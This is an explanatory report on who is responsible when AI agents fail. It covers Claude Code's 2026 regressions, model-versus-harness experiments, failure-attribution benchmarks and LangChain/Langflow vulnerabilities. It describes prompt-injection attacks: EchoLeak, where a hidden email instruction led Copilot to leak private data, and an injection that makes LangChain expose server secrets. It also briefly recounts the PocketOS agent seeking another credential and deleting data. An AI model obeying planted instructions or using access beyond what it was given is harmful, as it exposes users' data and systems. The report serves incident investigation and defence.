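In March, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. Effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and high effort sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results in much less time. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic wrote in its post-mortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. The March change is compatible with that statement, but Anthropic did knowingly choose a somewhat weaker setting for the product, which it announced in a dialog box.

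A bug made Claude Code keep deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code resends the session's history, including this reasoning, at every turn, and the servers keep a temporary copy, called a cache, to avoid processing it all again. The cache expires after an hour without activity. Engineers decided to save money at that point by deleting the older reasoning once, but a coding mistake repeated the deletion on every later turn. The model went on editing files with less and less information about why it had started, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The altered history also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance unusually fast.

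In April, Anthropic tried to make the wordy new Opus 4.7 more concise. It added a line to the system prompt asking for no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a practical use of the but-for test. In one evaluation, the length limit had lowered the performance of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. Anthropic had observed that wordiness helps Opus 4.7 with hard problems.

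Willison (2026) concluded in a blog post that "the models themselves were not to blame". That seems right about the cause, but it makes little difference to who was responsible, because Anthropic trained the model, ran the service and wrote Claude Code. The distinction matters more to a firm that pays to use Claude in its own agent. The 2025 bugs could have affected such a firm, but the 2026 changes would not have unless it had built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library that had the same faults.

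### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

The 2025 benchmarks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the effect on scores could be small. When the routing error was affecting 0.8% of requests, a test of 500 single-answer questions would have sent about four to the wrong servers. Four extra failures would have lowered the score by less than a point, which is less than scores vary by chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on a standard coding benchmark differed by up to six points. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests that run continuously on the live servers.

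Complaints helped less than they should have because they described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn criticized the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small function at a time. He has a point, since checking that the most probable token survives the narrowing step does not require a benchmark. But such a test might also have missed a bug that changed when debugging tools were running.

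In 2026, the bug that deleted reasoning got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and the staff's daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of those sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. The length limit had been tested for several weeks, but with too narrow a set of evaluations.

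### Experiments that swap one part

Researchers outside the companies have run more systematic comparisons, keeping the model and changing the orchestration layer, or the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard covers nine models and nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs. On a benchmark that tests how well agents use websites, Claude models did better with a layer called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models with one called SeeAct. On two other benchmarks, layers written for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues also highlight a ninefold difference in cost ($1,577 against $171) for a two-point difference in accuracy, but both the model and the layer changed in that comparison, so it cannot show which caused the difference.

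Several 2026 experiments found large effects from changing the orchestration layer. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) varied the layer around a single Claude Opus model, and accuracy on a set of research questions changed by up to 28 percentage points. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models in each of four layers, running every task four times. On 45 software bugs, MiniMax M3 averaged 62.8% in OpenCode, almost twice DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview's 32.2%, but in Codex CLI it averaged 30.6%, slightly below DeepSeek's 36.1%.

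Liu and Han ran seven models in three orchestration layers and, unlike most earlier comparisons, also repeated runs with nothing changed as a control. On 45 hard coding tasks, swapping the layer changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged agent. Swapping the model changed 26%. Many published differences between layers may therefore be noise, especially when they come from one run over a few dozen tasks.

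A few pairings in their data did show real effects. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two layers on a set of 445 tasks, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached its maximum length and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended at the length limit, and 33 of them failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other layers.

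*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that the orchestration layer hardly matters. It tested twelve models in five layers on 100 everyday tasks, with 53,100 runs in all. The models' average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the layers' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. A standard statistical breakdown attributed 95.7% of the variation in scores to the model, 0.36% to the layer, and 4.0% to the particular pairing of the two together with chance. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five layers, but it came first by only a hundredth of a point.

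Those percentages depend on which models are included, so they shouldn't be read as shares of blame. Very weak models widen the range of scores. Among the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the layer's rose to 16.5%. Opposite effects can also cancel out in the averages. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 4.3 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in a layer called Pi but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code.

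These scores mostly count unfinished tasks, which are much less serious than a deleted database. Koc and colleagues also graded safety, for example whether an agent kept private information out of an email. Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of runs, and the choice of model again mattered much more than the choice of layer. This measure is rough, because an answer can fail some of the criteria merely by leaving something out, and human graders upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked.

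*From Evidence to Action* (2026) shows more clearly why the orchestration layer could matter for harm. On one group of cases, the researchers moved the model GLM from the ZCode layer to Inspect. The rate at which it acted too early fell from 66% to 29%, while the rate at which it failed to act rose from 1% to 37%. The total failure rate barely changed, but when an agent can delete files or send money, failing to act usually does much less harm than acting too early.

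Compliance with rules can also depend on the orchestration layer. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. One Qwen model was the most compliant of the four when the layer included a reviewer, with 93.6% of cases correct, but the least compliant when it had to search for the policy, with 82.1%. The difference between models in the layer's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

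### When the effect belongs to the pair

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of many pairings of models and orchestration layers. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved in two of those layers, OpenHands and the more minimal PI.

| | OpenHands | PI | Effect of moving to PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 (57%) | 19 (30%) | −17 |
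| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (49%) | 38 (60%) | +7 |
| Effect of moving to GPT | −5 | +19 | |

Moving to PI lowers Claude's score by 17 tasks and raises GPT's by 7. If the model and the layer acted independently, both scores would change by about the same amount. The difference between the two changes, 24 tasks or 38 percentage points, is called the interaction.

Suppose one deployer runs Claude in PI and solves 19 tasks, while a competitor runs GPT in OpenHands and solves 31. The first deployer wants to know how much of the 12-task shortfall is due to the model. The answer depends on whether the model or the orchestration layer is swapped first, although both calculations are correct and add up to 12. Swapping the model first raises the score by 19, to 38, and swapping the layer then lowers it by 7, so the model accounts for more than the whole shortfall and PI was helping. If the layer is swapped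 first, the score rises by 17, to 36, then falls by 5 when the model is swapped. In that case, PI is responsible for more than the whole shortfall and Claude was helping.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders and assigns (19 − 5)/2 = 7 tasks to the model and (17 − 7)/2 = 5 to the layer. These shares add up to the total only because of the choice to average, which is much like the scaling step in Hu and colleagues' proposal. More data would make the four success rates more precise but would not establish that 7 and 5 are the true shares.

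The traces suggest one way such an interaction can arise. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs across two benchmarks hung on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands. Either a default limit in PI or a model that always set its own would have prevented the hangs, so PI is no more responsible for them than the model is. The hangs may explain only part of Claude's deficit.

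Sixty-three tasks is also a small sample. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 12 percentage points, so a gap of 38 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, Li and colleagues singled out this pair because the reversal was so clear, which makes chance a more likely explanation than the standard error suggests. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck.

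### What outsiders can test

Researchers could run these experiments because anyone can rent the models and obtain the orchestration layers, but they cannot inspect the servers. Li and colleagues sent every request to the model developer's own service to avoid differences between hosts, but could not see what happened inside it. In August 2025, an outsider might have discovered that Claude answered better through Vertex AI than through Anthropic, but not that a load balancer was the reason.

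Even Anthropic did not have all the evidence, because its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. Both times, the company credited users' reports with helping it find the faults.

Outsiders depend on what Anthropic discloses, and when. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticized Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the 2026 problems while users assumed the fault was their own. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and said it had documented the causes in full. Anthropic does admit embarrassing mistakes in its post-mortems, but outsiders cannot check the 16% figure or rule out a further cause, and the company has not published how many people the 2026 changes affected. A deployer whose agent wrecked a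 project in early April 2026 could have saved every message and tool call and still not known that Claude Code was deleting the model's reasoning between turns.

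## Experiments in finding the failing step

Even with a complete trace, someone has to find the step where the agent went wrong. Engineers usually do this by hand, reading dozens or hundreds of messages. Since 2025 researchers have tried to automate this with language models and other software, a task they call automated failure attribution. Most of their experiments use teams of agents, in which the orchestration layer gives the agents different jobs and passes messages between them.

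### A ten-step failure

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in terms of the trace of a failed run, h1, h2, ..., hn, where each h is one agent's output at one step. Human annotators mark step e, the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. An attribution method reads the trace and predicts which step is e. Step accuracy is the share of traces in which the prediction is correct. Agent accuracy is the share in which the predicted step belongs to the agent that made the error, even if the step is wrong.

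In this invented run, a team of agents has to price a two-night trip. The hotel costs $180 a night and the train $90, so the right answer is $450.

| Step | Agent | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the hotel price and the train fare |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens the hotel's page |
| 3 | Searcher | Reports $180 for the whole stay |
| 4 | Planner | Asks again for the train fare |
| 5 | Searcher | Reports $90 |
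| 6 | Searcher | Lists both prices: hotel $180, train $90 |
| 7 | Calculator | Adds them to get $270 |
| 8 | Checker | Repeats the addition and approves it |
| 9 | Planner | Drafts the answer |
| 10 | Planner | Tells the user that the trip costs $270 |

The error enters at step 3. A method that picks step 6 scores 1 for the agent and 0 for the step. An engineer who trusted it would look at how the Searcher writes summaries and might never look at how it reads prices. A method that picks step 8 scores 0 on both, although the Checker could have caught the mistake. Correcting the price at step 6 or 8 would also have saved the answer, so choosing the earliest error is a convention. It assigns the failure to the agent that introduced the mistake rather than to any agent that let it through.

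### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task and a benchmark for it called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 agent teams that were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, and their traces have at most ten steps. The remaining team was Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents whose traces have up to 130 steps.

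The benchmark's definition of a decisive error resembles the but-for test. An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success, and if several errors qualify, the earliest counts. But the definition also allows every later action to be corrected. Taken literally, this would make a harmless slip at step 1 decisive, since a run that is correct from then on succeeds.

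Three experts read the traces and judged which mistakes were serious enough to count. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The work took 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations, and the three discussed those cases until they agreed.

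Zhang, Yin and colleagues then used GPT-4o to find the errors with three methods. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In binary search, it judges which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. The table gives the scores when the model was also given the correct answer to the original question.

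| Method | Agent, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, short traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading everything at once was the best way to find the failing agent, but on short traces it was worse than chance at finding the failing step. Reading step by step was better at finding the step, but used about five times as much text on long traces. Without the correct answer, the step-by-step method's step accuracy on short traces fell to 15.3%, which is also below chance. On long traces, it did slightly better without the answer, 8.8% against 7.0%, a difference of about one trace. This result, from a table by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, contradicts their statement that having the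 answer helped in every case.

A combined method, in which GPT-4o first read the whole trace to choose an agent and then went through that agent's steps one by one, raised step accuracy on long traces to 12.3%. On the longest traces, all three basic methods scored close to zero.

The methods were more useful in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each method attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as the annotators had. That is enough for a developer to decide what to improve next, but it doesn't help much in a dispute over a single failure, such as a deleted database.

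### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported tests of five commercial models on part of Who&When. Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 82% of the long traces, and GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the short ones. The older Opus 4.8 had the best step accuracy on long traces, at 39%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long traces, so Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 and Opus 5 in 10. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

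The same researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out the failing step. They did this for seven small open models. On short traces, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen named the right step 14% of the time with the best prompt, while the probe found it 48% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models hold information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. This is probably true to some extent, but the comparison favors the probe because it was trained on annotated examples from the benchmark and the prompted model saw none.

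*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score. Its software uses no language model to find the error. It represents each step by the words and letter sequences in it, and learns from annotated failures to rank the faulty step above the others. It found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 failures that other researchers had made by inserting errors into runs, but in 27.1% of 218 failures that had occurred naturally. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with no training on the task, found the step in 23.9% of the natural failures, only seven fewer than *RecordRoute*.

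Inserted errors may leave stylistic clues that natural errors don't. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in the artificial traces and removed the users' questions, the software still found 86.8% of the errors, so it can hardly have been following the reasoning. An investigator should therefore give more weight to the 27% figure.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 natural failures averaging 156 steps. Half of them continued for at least 48 steps after the original error. In one, a real version of the hotel mistake, an agent planning a trip treated a nightly price as the total for two nights at step 73. No later check caught the error, though one corrected a different sum. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of the failures and the responsible agent in 51.1%. Always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task would have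 identified the responsible agent in 40.3%.

People also disagree about these traces. Two annotators who independently marked the same failure chose the same agent 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 traces, mostly for problems such as ambiguity or weak evidence. The final labels are presumably better than a single annotator's opinion, but some of the answers counted as software errors may still be defensible readings of the trace. For the same reason, an expert witness who confidently names one step deserves some skepticism.

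Language models also disagree with each other. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three models the same failed answers, correct answers and definitions of failure, and they classified some failures differently. It also found that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system reported no error and produced a plausible but unusable answer. In those cases, people may not look for the cause until the damage appears elsewhere.

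### Fourteen kinds of failure

MAST, a 2025 classification by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, sorts failures by kind instead of by step. It has 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
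| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking nothing or too little; checking incorrectly |

System design is the largest group, with roughly two fifths of the failures that the Berkeley researchers counted. That figure doesn't measure the orchestration layer's share of the blame, because the group includes behavior that could come from either the model or the orchestration layer. An agent that repeats a step may have a weak model, or its orchestration layer may have cut the earlier attempt out of the prompt. A stronger model might avoid the repetition, and a few lines of code in the loop could detect it, so the category alone doesn't show who should have fixed the problem.

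MAST also comes from agent teams that shared one orchestrator and one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, as they might if they belonged to different companies. Three of MAST's failure modes do not arise there, including lost conversation history, because the agents have no common history. Other failures occur instead, such as an agent relying on another's unchecked confirmation. An investigator may also have no single trace to read.

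### Comparing runs, training and intervention

Another approach compares failed runs with successful ones instead of inferring the cause from a single failed trace. Suppose the trip-pricing team tries the job 20 times and fails 12 times. If the Searcher took the price from a list of search results in 11 of the 12 failures and one of the 8 successes, that step becomes the main suspected cause. Duan and colleagues cite several methods that learn from successful runs in this way. The evidence is still a correlation. The Searcher may have used the list only when the hotel's own page was down, and the outage may have caused other problems too.

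Other researchers train a model specifically for attribution. *AgenTracer* (2025) argues that the field had too few examples for this, since by its count MAST and Who&When supplied only 200 and 127 annotated traces. It presents an automated pipeline that produces annotated failures, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them by reinforcement learning. A trained attributor takes little compute to run, but it may have learned patterns specific to the systems in its training data. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent frameworks absent from its training data, it found the right step in 49.0% of the artificial failures, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always picking the last step.

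Intervention gives better evidence of cause. *DoVer* (2025) tests each proposed explanation by changing the suspect message or plan and running the system again to see whether the result improves. This applies the but-for test to the actual system. It can also refute a plausible explanation. If the investigator corrects the Searcher's price at step 3 and the team still answers $270, something else must also be wrong.

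*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to workflows built on low-code platforms such as Dify and n8n. Its program, FlowFixer, writes checks for what each component should produce, picks a component likely to be at fault, edits the workflow and reruns it. It repaired 71.3% of the failed workflows. But a successful repair does not necessarily identify the original cause. An investigator could put the right price into the Searcher's list at step 6, or even write "$450" at step 10, and either change would correct the answer.

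Intervention experiments need many runs because an agent's results vary by chance. Suppose the Searcher reads the price correctly 40% of the time when rerun from step 3 with nothing changed, and 80% of the time when told to check the units. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 28 percentage points, so a 40-point gap could well be due to chance. Thirty runs of each version reduce the standard error to about 12 points, but this takes 60 runs to test one step and 600 to test all ten.

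The investigator also has to restore the system to its earlier state, which requires checkpoints, or saved copies of everything the agents were working with. *DoVer* reports that adding checkpoints to existing systems took considerable engineering, and that orchestration layers whose workings are hidden would need further tools. Payments and deletions can only be rerun on a dummy system, where the agent may behave differently. The original model may also have changed or disappeared. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that reproducing a failure means controlling, replaying or at least logging the random parts of a run, and that current testing tools offer little support for this.

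### From a step to a company

Even if an investigator does all of this and proves that the Searcher misread the price at step 3, that does not identify the responsible company. In the 126 generated teams of Who&When, every agent ran on GPT-4o, so blaming one agent rather than another did not distinguish between model developers. The Searcher consists of a model, a set of instructions and some tools. The model may have misread the page, or the instructions may not have mentioned nightly rates. The browser tool may have dropped the words "per night" when it turned the page into text, or the hotel may have left them out. Each explanation points to a different party. To find out which is right, the investigator would have to swap the model or the orchestration layer, as in the experiments that followed Claude's drops in quality.

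Some causes never appear in a trace. In the PocketOS case, an attribution method would probably have picked the agent's search for another credential or the deletion command. Either answer would be reasonable, but both would leave out that Railway's API deleted data without a delay and that PocketOS had no recent backup elsewhere. The method can only pick a step, and a missing safeguard doesn't produce one. Crane also created the token before the run began, so the trace wouldn't include that either.

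Faults in the orchestration layer or the host can look like mistakes by the model. When Claude Code was deleting the model's earlier reasoning, an attribution method could have picked the first confused step. That answer would have been correct by the benchmark's rules but could have sent the engineers to the wrong part of the system. The benchmarks rarely test for this. Zhang, Feng and colleagues excluded runs that failed because of infrastructure, since those were not completed attempts at the task. Ma and colleagues, however, include network trouble and unavailable services among FlowFixer's possible causes. Their platforms record each component's settings and status as well as its text, which makes such faults easier to see.

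The rules for choosing the failing step also involve judgments about responsibility. In LongRCA Bench, if one agent gives a mistaken instruction and another carries it out faithfully, the annotators mark the instruction as the root cause. This makes sense for debugging, because the engineer wants to correct the instruction. But if the two agents belong to different companies, applying this rule means excusing the agent that carried out the instruction, whereas a court might ask whether that agent should have noticed the mistake.

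### What investigators need on record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a broader kind of investigation, modeled partly on aviation, that looks for three kinds of cause. System factors are choices made in development, such as training data, standing instructions and the code of the orchestration layer. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and whatever the agent reads. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind. Cognitive errors come closest in time to the harm but arise from the other two kinds of cause, and they are mostly what the step-finding benchmarks locate.

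Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that outside researchers discovered and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would disclose private information without the user doing anything. Public accounts show that a prompt injection was possible and that Copilot's filters did not stop it, but they don't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or treated it as suspicious and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues say, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and documents on the filters before and after the fix.

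The table groups the records they recommend keeping. The last column gives the likely holder, which depends on who runs each part.

| Record | What it can help establish | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, user requests and material the agent read | Whether the task was unclear or someone planted an instruction | Operator of the orchestration layer |
| Model outputs and reasoning text | Where an error first appeared | Model developer and operator of the orchestration layer |
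| Logs from filters and permission checks | Whether a guardrail failed or was off | Operator of the orchestration layer |
| Exact versions, settings and change logs | Whether an update caused the problem, and how to rerun the agent | Developers of the model and the orchestration layer |
| Accounts, permissions and installed software | What the agent could reach | Deployer or user |
| State of the tool before and after, with any errors | What the action did | Host or owner of the tool |

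More complete records seem to help. Zheng and colleagues cite TraceElephant, a benchmark on which attribution improved substantially when the method had access to the full execution trace. But no single party is likely to have everything listed in the table. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that cloud companies and deployers often monitor their own systems but may be unable to see what an agent does downstream. A model developer, for instance, may have every message but no information about a database the agent destroyed.

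A common format makes it easier to combine these records. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, now includes conventions for recording model calls and agent activity across different frameworks, and Huo and colleagues report that companies have begun to adopt them. Open-source tools such as Langfuse store model calls, tool calls and timings in a searchable form. But a standard only sets the format of the records, and someone still has to turn on recording, keep the results and agree to share them.

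Many companies delete their records quickly. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Companies have good reasons to limit storage, since traces can contain medical details, trade secrets or passwords. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or the stakes are higher, for instance when an agent can make purchases. They would put redacted logs in the initial report and give investigators the full version on request.

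The companies that hold the records may also be at fault. Ezell and colleagues observe that uncertainty about liability discourages organizations from documenting incidents and sharing what they find. Public incident databases rarely contain logs because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. Without a regulator's demand or a court order, a deployer may see only what its suppliers choose to release.

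Investigators also need to know which agent acted. A host's log may not show this, since few agents have their own identifier. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing user, session and component identifiers with every log, along with a note of how the agent obtained its access. A deployer alone can do part of this by issuing a separate credential to each agent. Investigators could then distinguish the agent's commands from its owner's in the host's log, unless the agent used someone else's token, as the one at PocketOS did.

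## Flaws in agent frameworks, from LangChain to MCP

A fault in an agent framework is easier to locate than the cause of a model's bad decision, because the framework's code is predictable and usually public. Fixing the fault everywhere is harder, since thousands of companies may have built on the same library. The maintainers can publish a correction, but each company has to install it, and the maintainers don't know who most of those companies are.

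Maintainers and researchers also disagree about what counts as a fault. In December 2025 the maintainers of LangChain, one of the most widely used frameworks, accepted that its way of saving data was unsafe and changed it. A few months later, Anthropic declined to change how the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard it created for connecting models to tools, starts programs on a computer. Researchers had reported this as a critical vulnerability, but Anthropic replied that the behavior was "expected".

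### How LangChain mistook data for its own objects

A running program holds its data in memory as objects, such as a message with a sender, a text and a time. To save an object, the program converts it to plain text (serialization), and later it rebuilds the object from that text (deserialization). LangChain adds a reserved key to the saved text of its own objects so that it can recognize them when it loads them.

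Ordinary data can contain the same key by chance, or an attacker can put it there. A safe serializer alters ("escapes") the key in such data so that the loader treats it as plain content. LangChain's serializer didn't do this, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-68664. According to NIST, the US standards agency that runs a public vulnerability database, LangChain treated user-controlled data with that key as a legitimate object when it loaded the data back.

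One kind of LangChain object represents a secret, such as the key to a paid model service, but holds only the secret's name. When LangChain loaded the object, it could look up the real value in the server's environment variables, where many applications keep their passwords. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), a report for the security company Cyera, explained that this lookup was on by default. An attacker who slipped a fake object of this kind into saved data could therefore make LangChain replace the name with the secret.

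The attacker could reach the serialization functions indirectly. LangChain's advisory identified 12 features that used them internally, including ones that stream a model's answers and keep a chat's history. A prompt injection could lead the model to put the fake object in the metadata fields of its response. If the application then streamed or logged the response, LangChain would save and reload it, and the secret would appear in the result. The attacker would still need some way to see that result. The model contributes to this version of the attack only by producing text, which the framework should not have allowed to retrieve a secret.

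LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the langchain-core package, which now escapes the key. The package also looks up secrets only if a developer turns that feature on, restricts which types of object can load, and blocks one template language by default. Tokarev describes these three changes as breaking, meaning applications that relied on the old behavior may stop working after the update.

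### Scores of 8.2 and 9.3

Security teams often decide what to fix first using CVSS, a standard formula that scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Tokarev gives this flaw 9.3, which counts as critical. NIST's ratings work out at 8.2, which counts as high. NIST judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network with little difficulty, and without needing an account or any action by a user. It rated the possible harm as high for confidentiality, low for data integrity and none for availability.

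The formula also takes into account whether the harm can spread beyond the flawed component to something under separate control. NIST judged that it can't. Changing only that rating gives a score of exactly 9.3, so it probably explains the whole difference. Both ratings are defensible, because the secret sits in the application's own environment but may open a database or a cloud account somewhere else. What it opens depends on which keys the deployer put on the server, which neither score can reflect.

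### The LangGraph flaws

LangGraph is LangChain's companion library for agents that keep state between steps. It saves the agent's messages and progress as checkpoints in a database. The table lists two flaws in LangGraph and three in LangChain itself.

| Flaw | What the library did | What an attacker needed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, prompt loading | Opened whatever file a prompt template named | An application that loads templates from outsiders | 7.5 |
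| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Treated marked data as its own object | Influence over data that LangChain saves and reloads | 8.2 or 9.3 |
| LangGraph, CVE-2025-67644 | Put a search field's name into a database query unchecked | An application that lets users choose the field | 7.3 |
| LangGraph, CVE-2026-28277 | Rebuilt objects from saved checkpoints without enough checks | Permission to write to the checkpoint database | 6.8 |
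| LangChain, CVE-2026-44843 | Loaded run data with too broad a list of allowed objects | An application that accepts structured input unchecked | 8.2 |

CVE-2025-67644 is a SQL injection flaw, a kind of mistake web developers have known about for decades. The developers had protected the value a user searched for but not the name of the field being searched. If a company let employees search their own conversations with an agent and choose which field to search, any employee could read everyone's conversations.

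The flaw described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) is much less alarming. It lets an attacker who can write to the checkpoint database run code, but in most deployments, an attacker with that access has already broken in. LangGraph's maintainers had no evidence of attacks and knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. They fixed it in version 1.0.10 anyway, to limit the damage after a break-in.

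A CVE is therefore weak evidence of negligence by itself. Maintainers who publish every improvement of this kind will collect more CVEs than maintainers who publish none, so the count a lawyer or customer sees may reflect the maintainers' honesty as much as their mistakes.

### Before and after the patch

Before CVE-2025-68664 became public, LangChain's maintainers were in the best position to prevent it. An application developer using LangChain to stream an answer had no reason to suspect that it would serialize and reload the answer. The type of mistake was also familiar. Tokarev compares it to Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in which a popular logging library treated specially marked text as an instruction. Even without knowing which library was faulty, the deployer could have limited the harm by giving the server only the keys it needed.

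Once a patch exists, more of the responsibility moves to whoever runs the application. Updating may take an afternoon, and leaving a known vulnerability open is hard to defend. (Open-source licenses usually supply the code "as is", so the maintainers may owe nothing before or after the patch.) But a company can only update a library it knows it uses. Tokarev points out that LangChain is often a component of another library, so a company may never have chosen it. The CVE also appeared at a bad time, on the evening of 23 December 2025, and NIST published its ratings 21 days later. A team that waited for the ratings before deciding what to patch first would have been exposed for those three weeks.

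Attackers reportedly began exploiting CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in the open-source agent-building tool Langflow, within 20 hours of its disclosure. If a fix is available at disclosure, and disclosure is equally likely at any time of the week, a team that installs updates once a week has about a 12% chance (20 hours out of 168) of updating within those 20 hours. A team that updates every day has an 83% chance. Daily updates have their own dangers, because a new version can break the application or contain malicious code.

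Blaming the deployer for not updating is reasonable if the break-in happens three months after disclosure, but much less so if it happens the next morning. Disclosure also helps attackers, because a published fix shows them where to look. During the first day, a deployer's protection depends mostly on earlier decisions, such as keeping the tool off the public internet.

Sometimes a deployer has no patch to install. OX Security reported a separate Langflow flaw on 11 January 2026. According to the company's technical write-up, Langflow's maintainers didn't directly acknowledge the report until 18 March, 66 days later, despite repeated attempts to reach them. OX found more than 915 Langflow servers open to the internet, although Langflow is designed to run locally. The people who put those servers online share responsibility for the exposure, but during those 66 days only the maintainers both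 knew about the flaw and could fix it.

### A function for trusted data only

Some functions are inherently unsafe, and their maintainers warn developers to use them only with trusted data. LangChain's `load()`, which rebuilds saved objects, is one of them. In the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects*, the maintainers tell developers not to pass it user-controlled data or use it to read requests from a website. A developer who does so anyway is mostly to blame for any resulting harm. Reducing each customer's message to plain text first would usually prevent it.

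But the advisory concerns CVE-2026-44843, where LangChain had broken its own rule. Three older features loaded the inputs and outputs of an agent's run, which could contain an attacker's data, and allowed almost any LangChain object. All three were among the 12 features affected by the earlier flaw. A developer could use them without calling `load()` directly, and LangChain had not yet marked them as outdated. The maintainers note that an application was exposed only if it also accepted structured data from outsiders and failed to check it. Application developers were therefore partly responsible, but the unsafe call was in LangChain's code.

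The same release fixed a gap that had let some crafted data go unescaped. Companies that had promptly installed the December update needed this one too.

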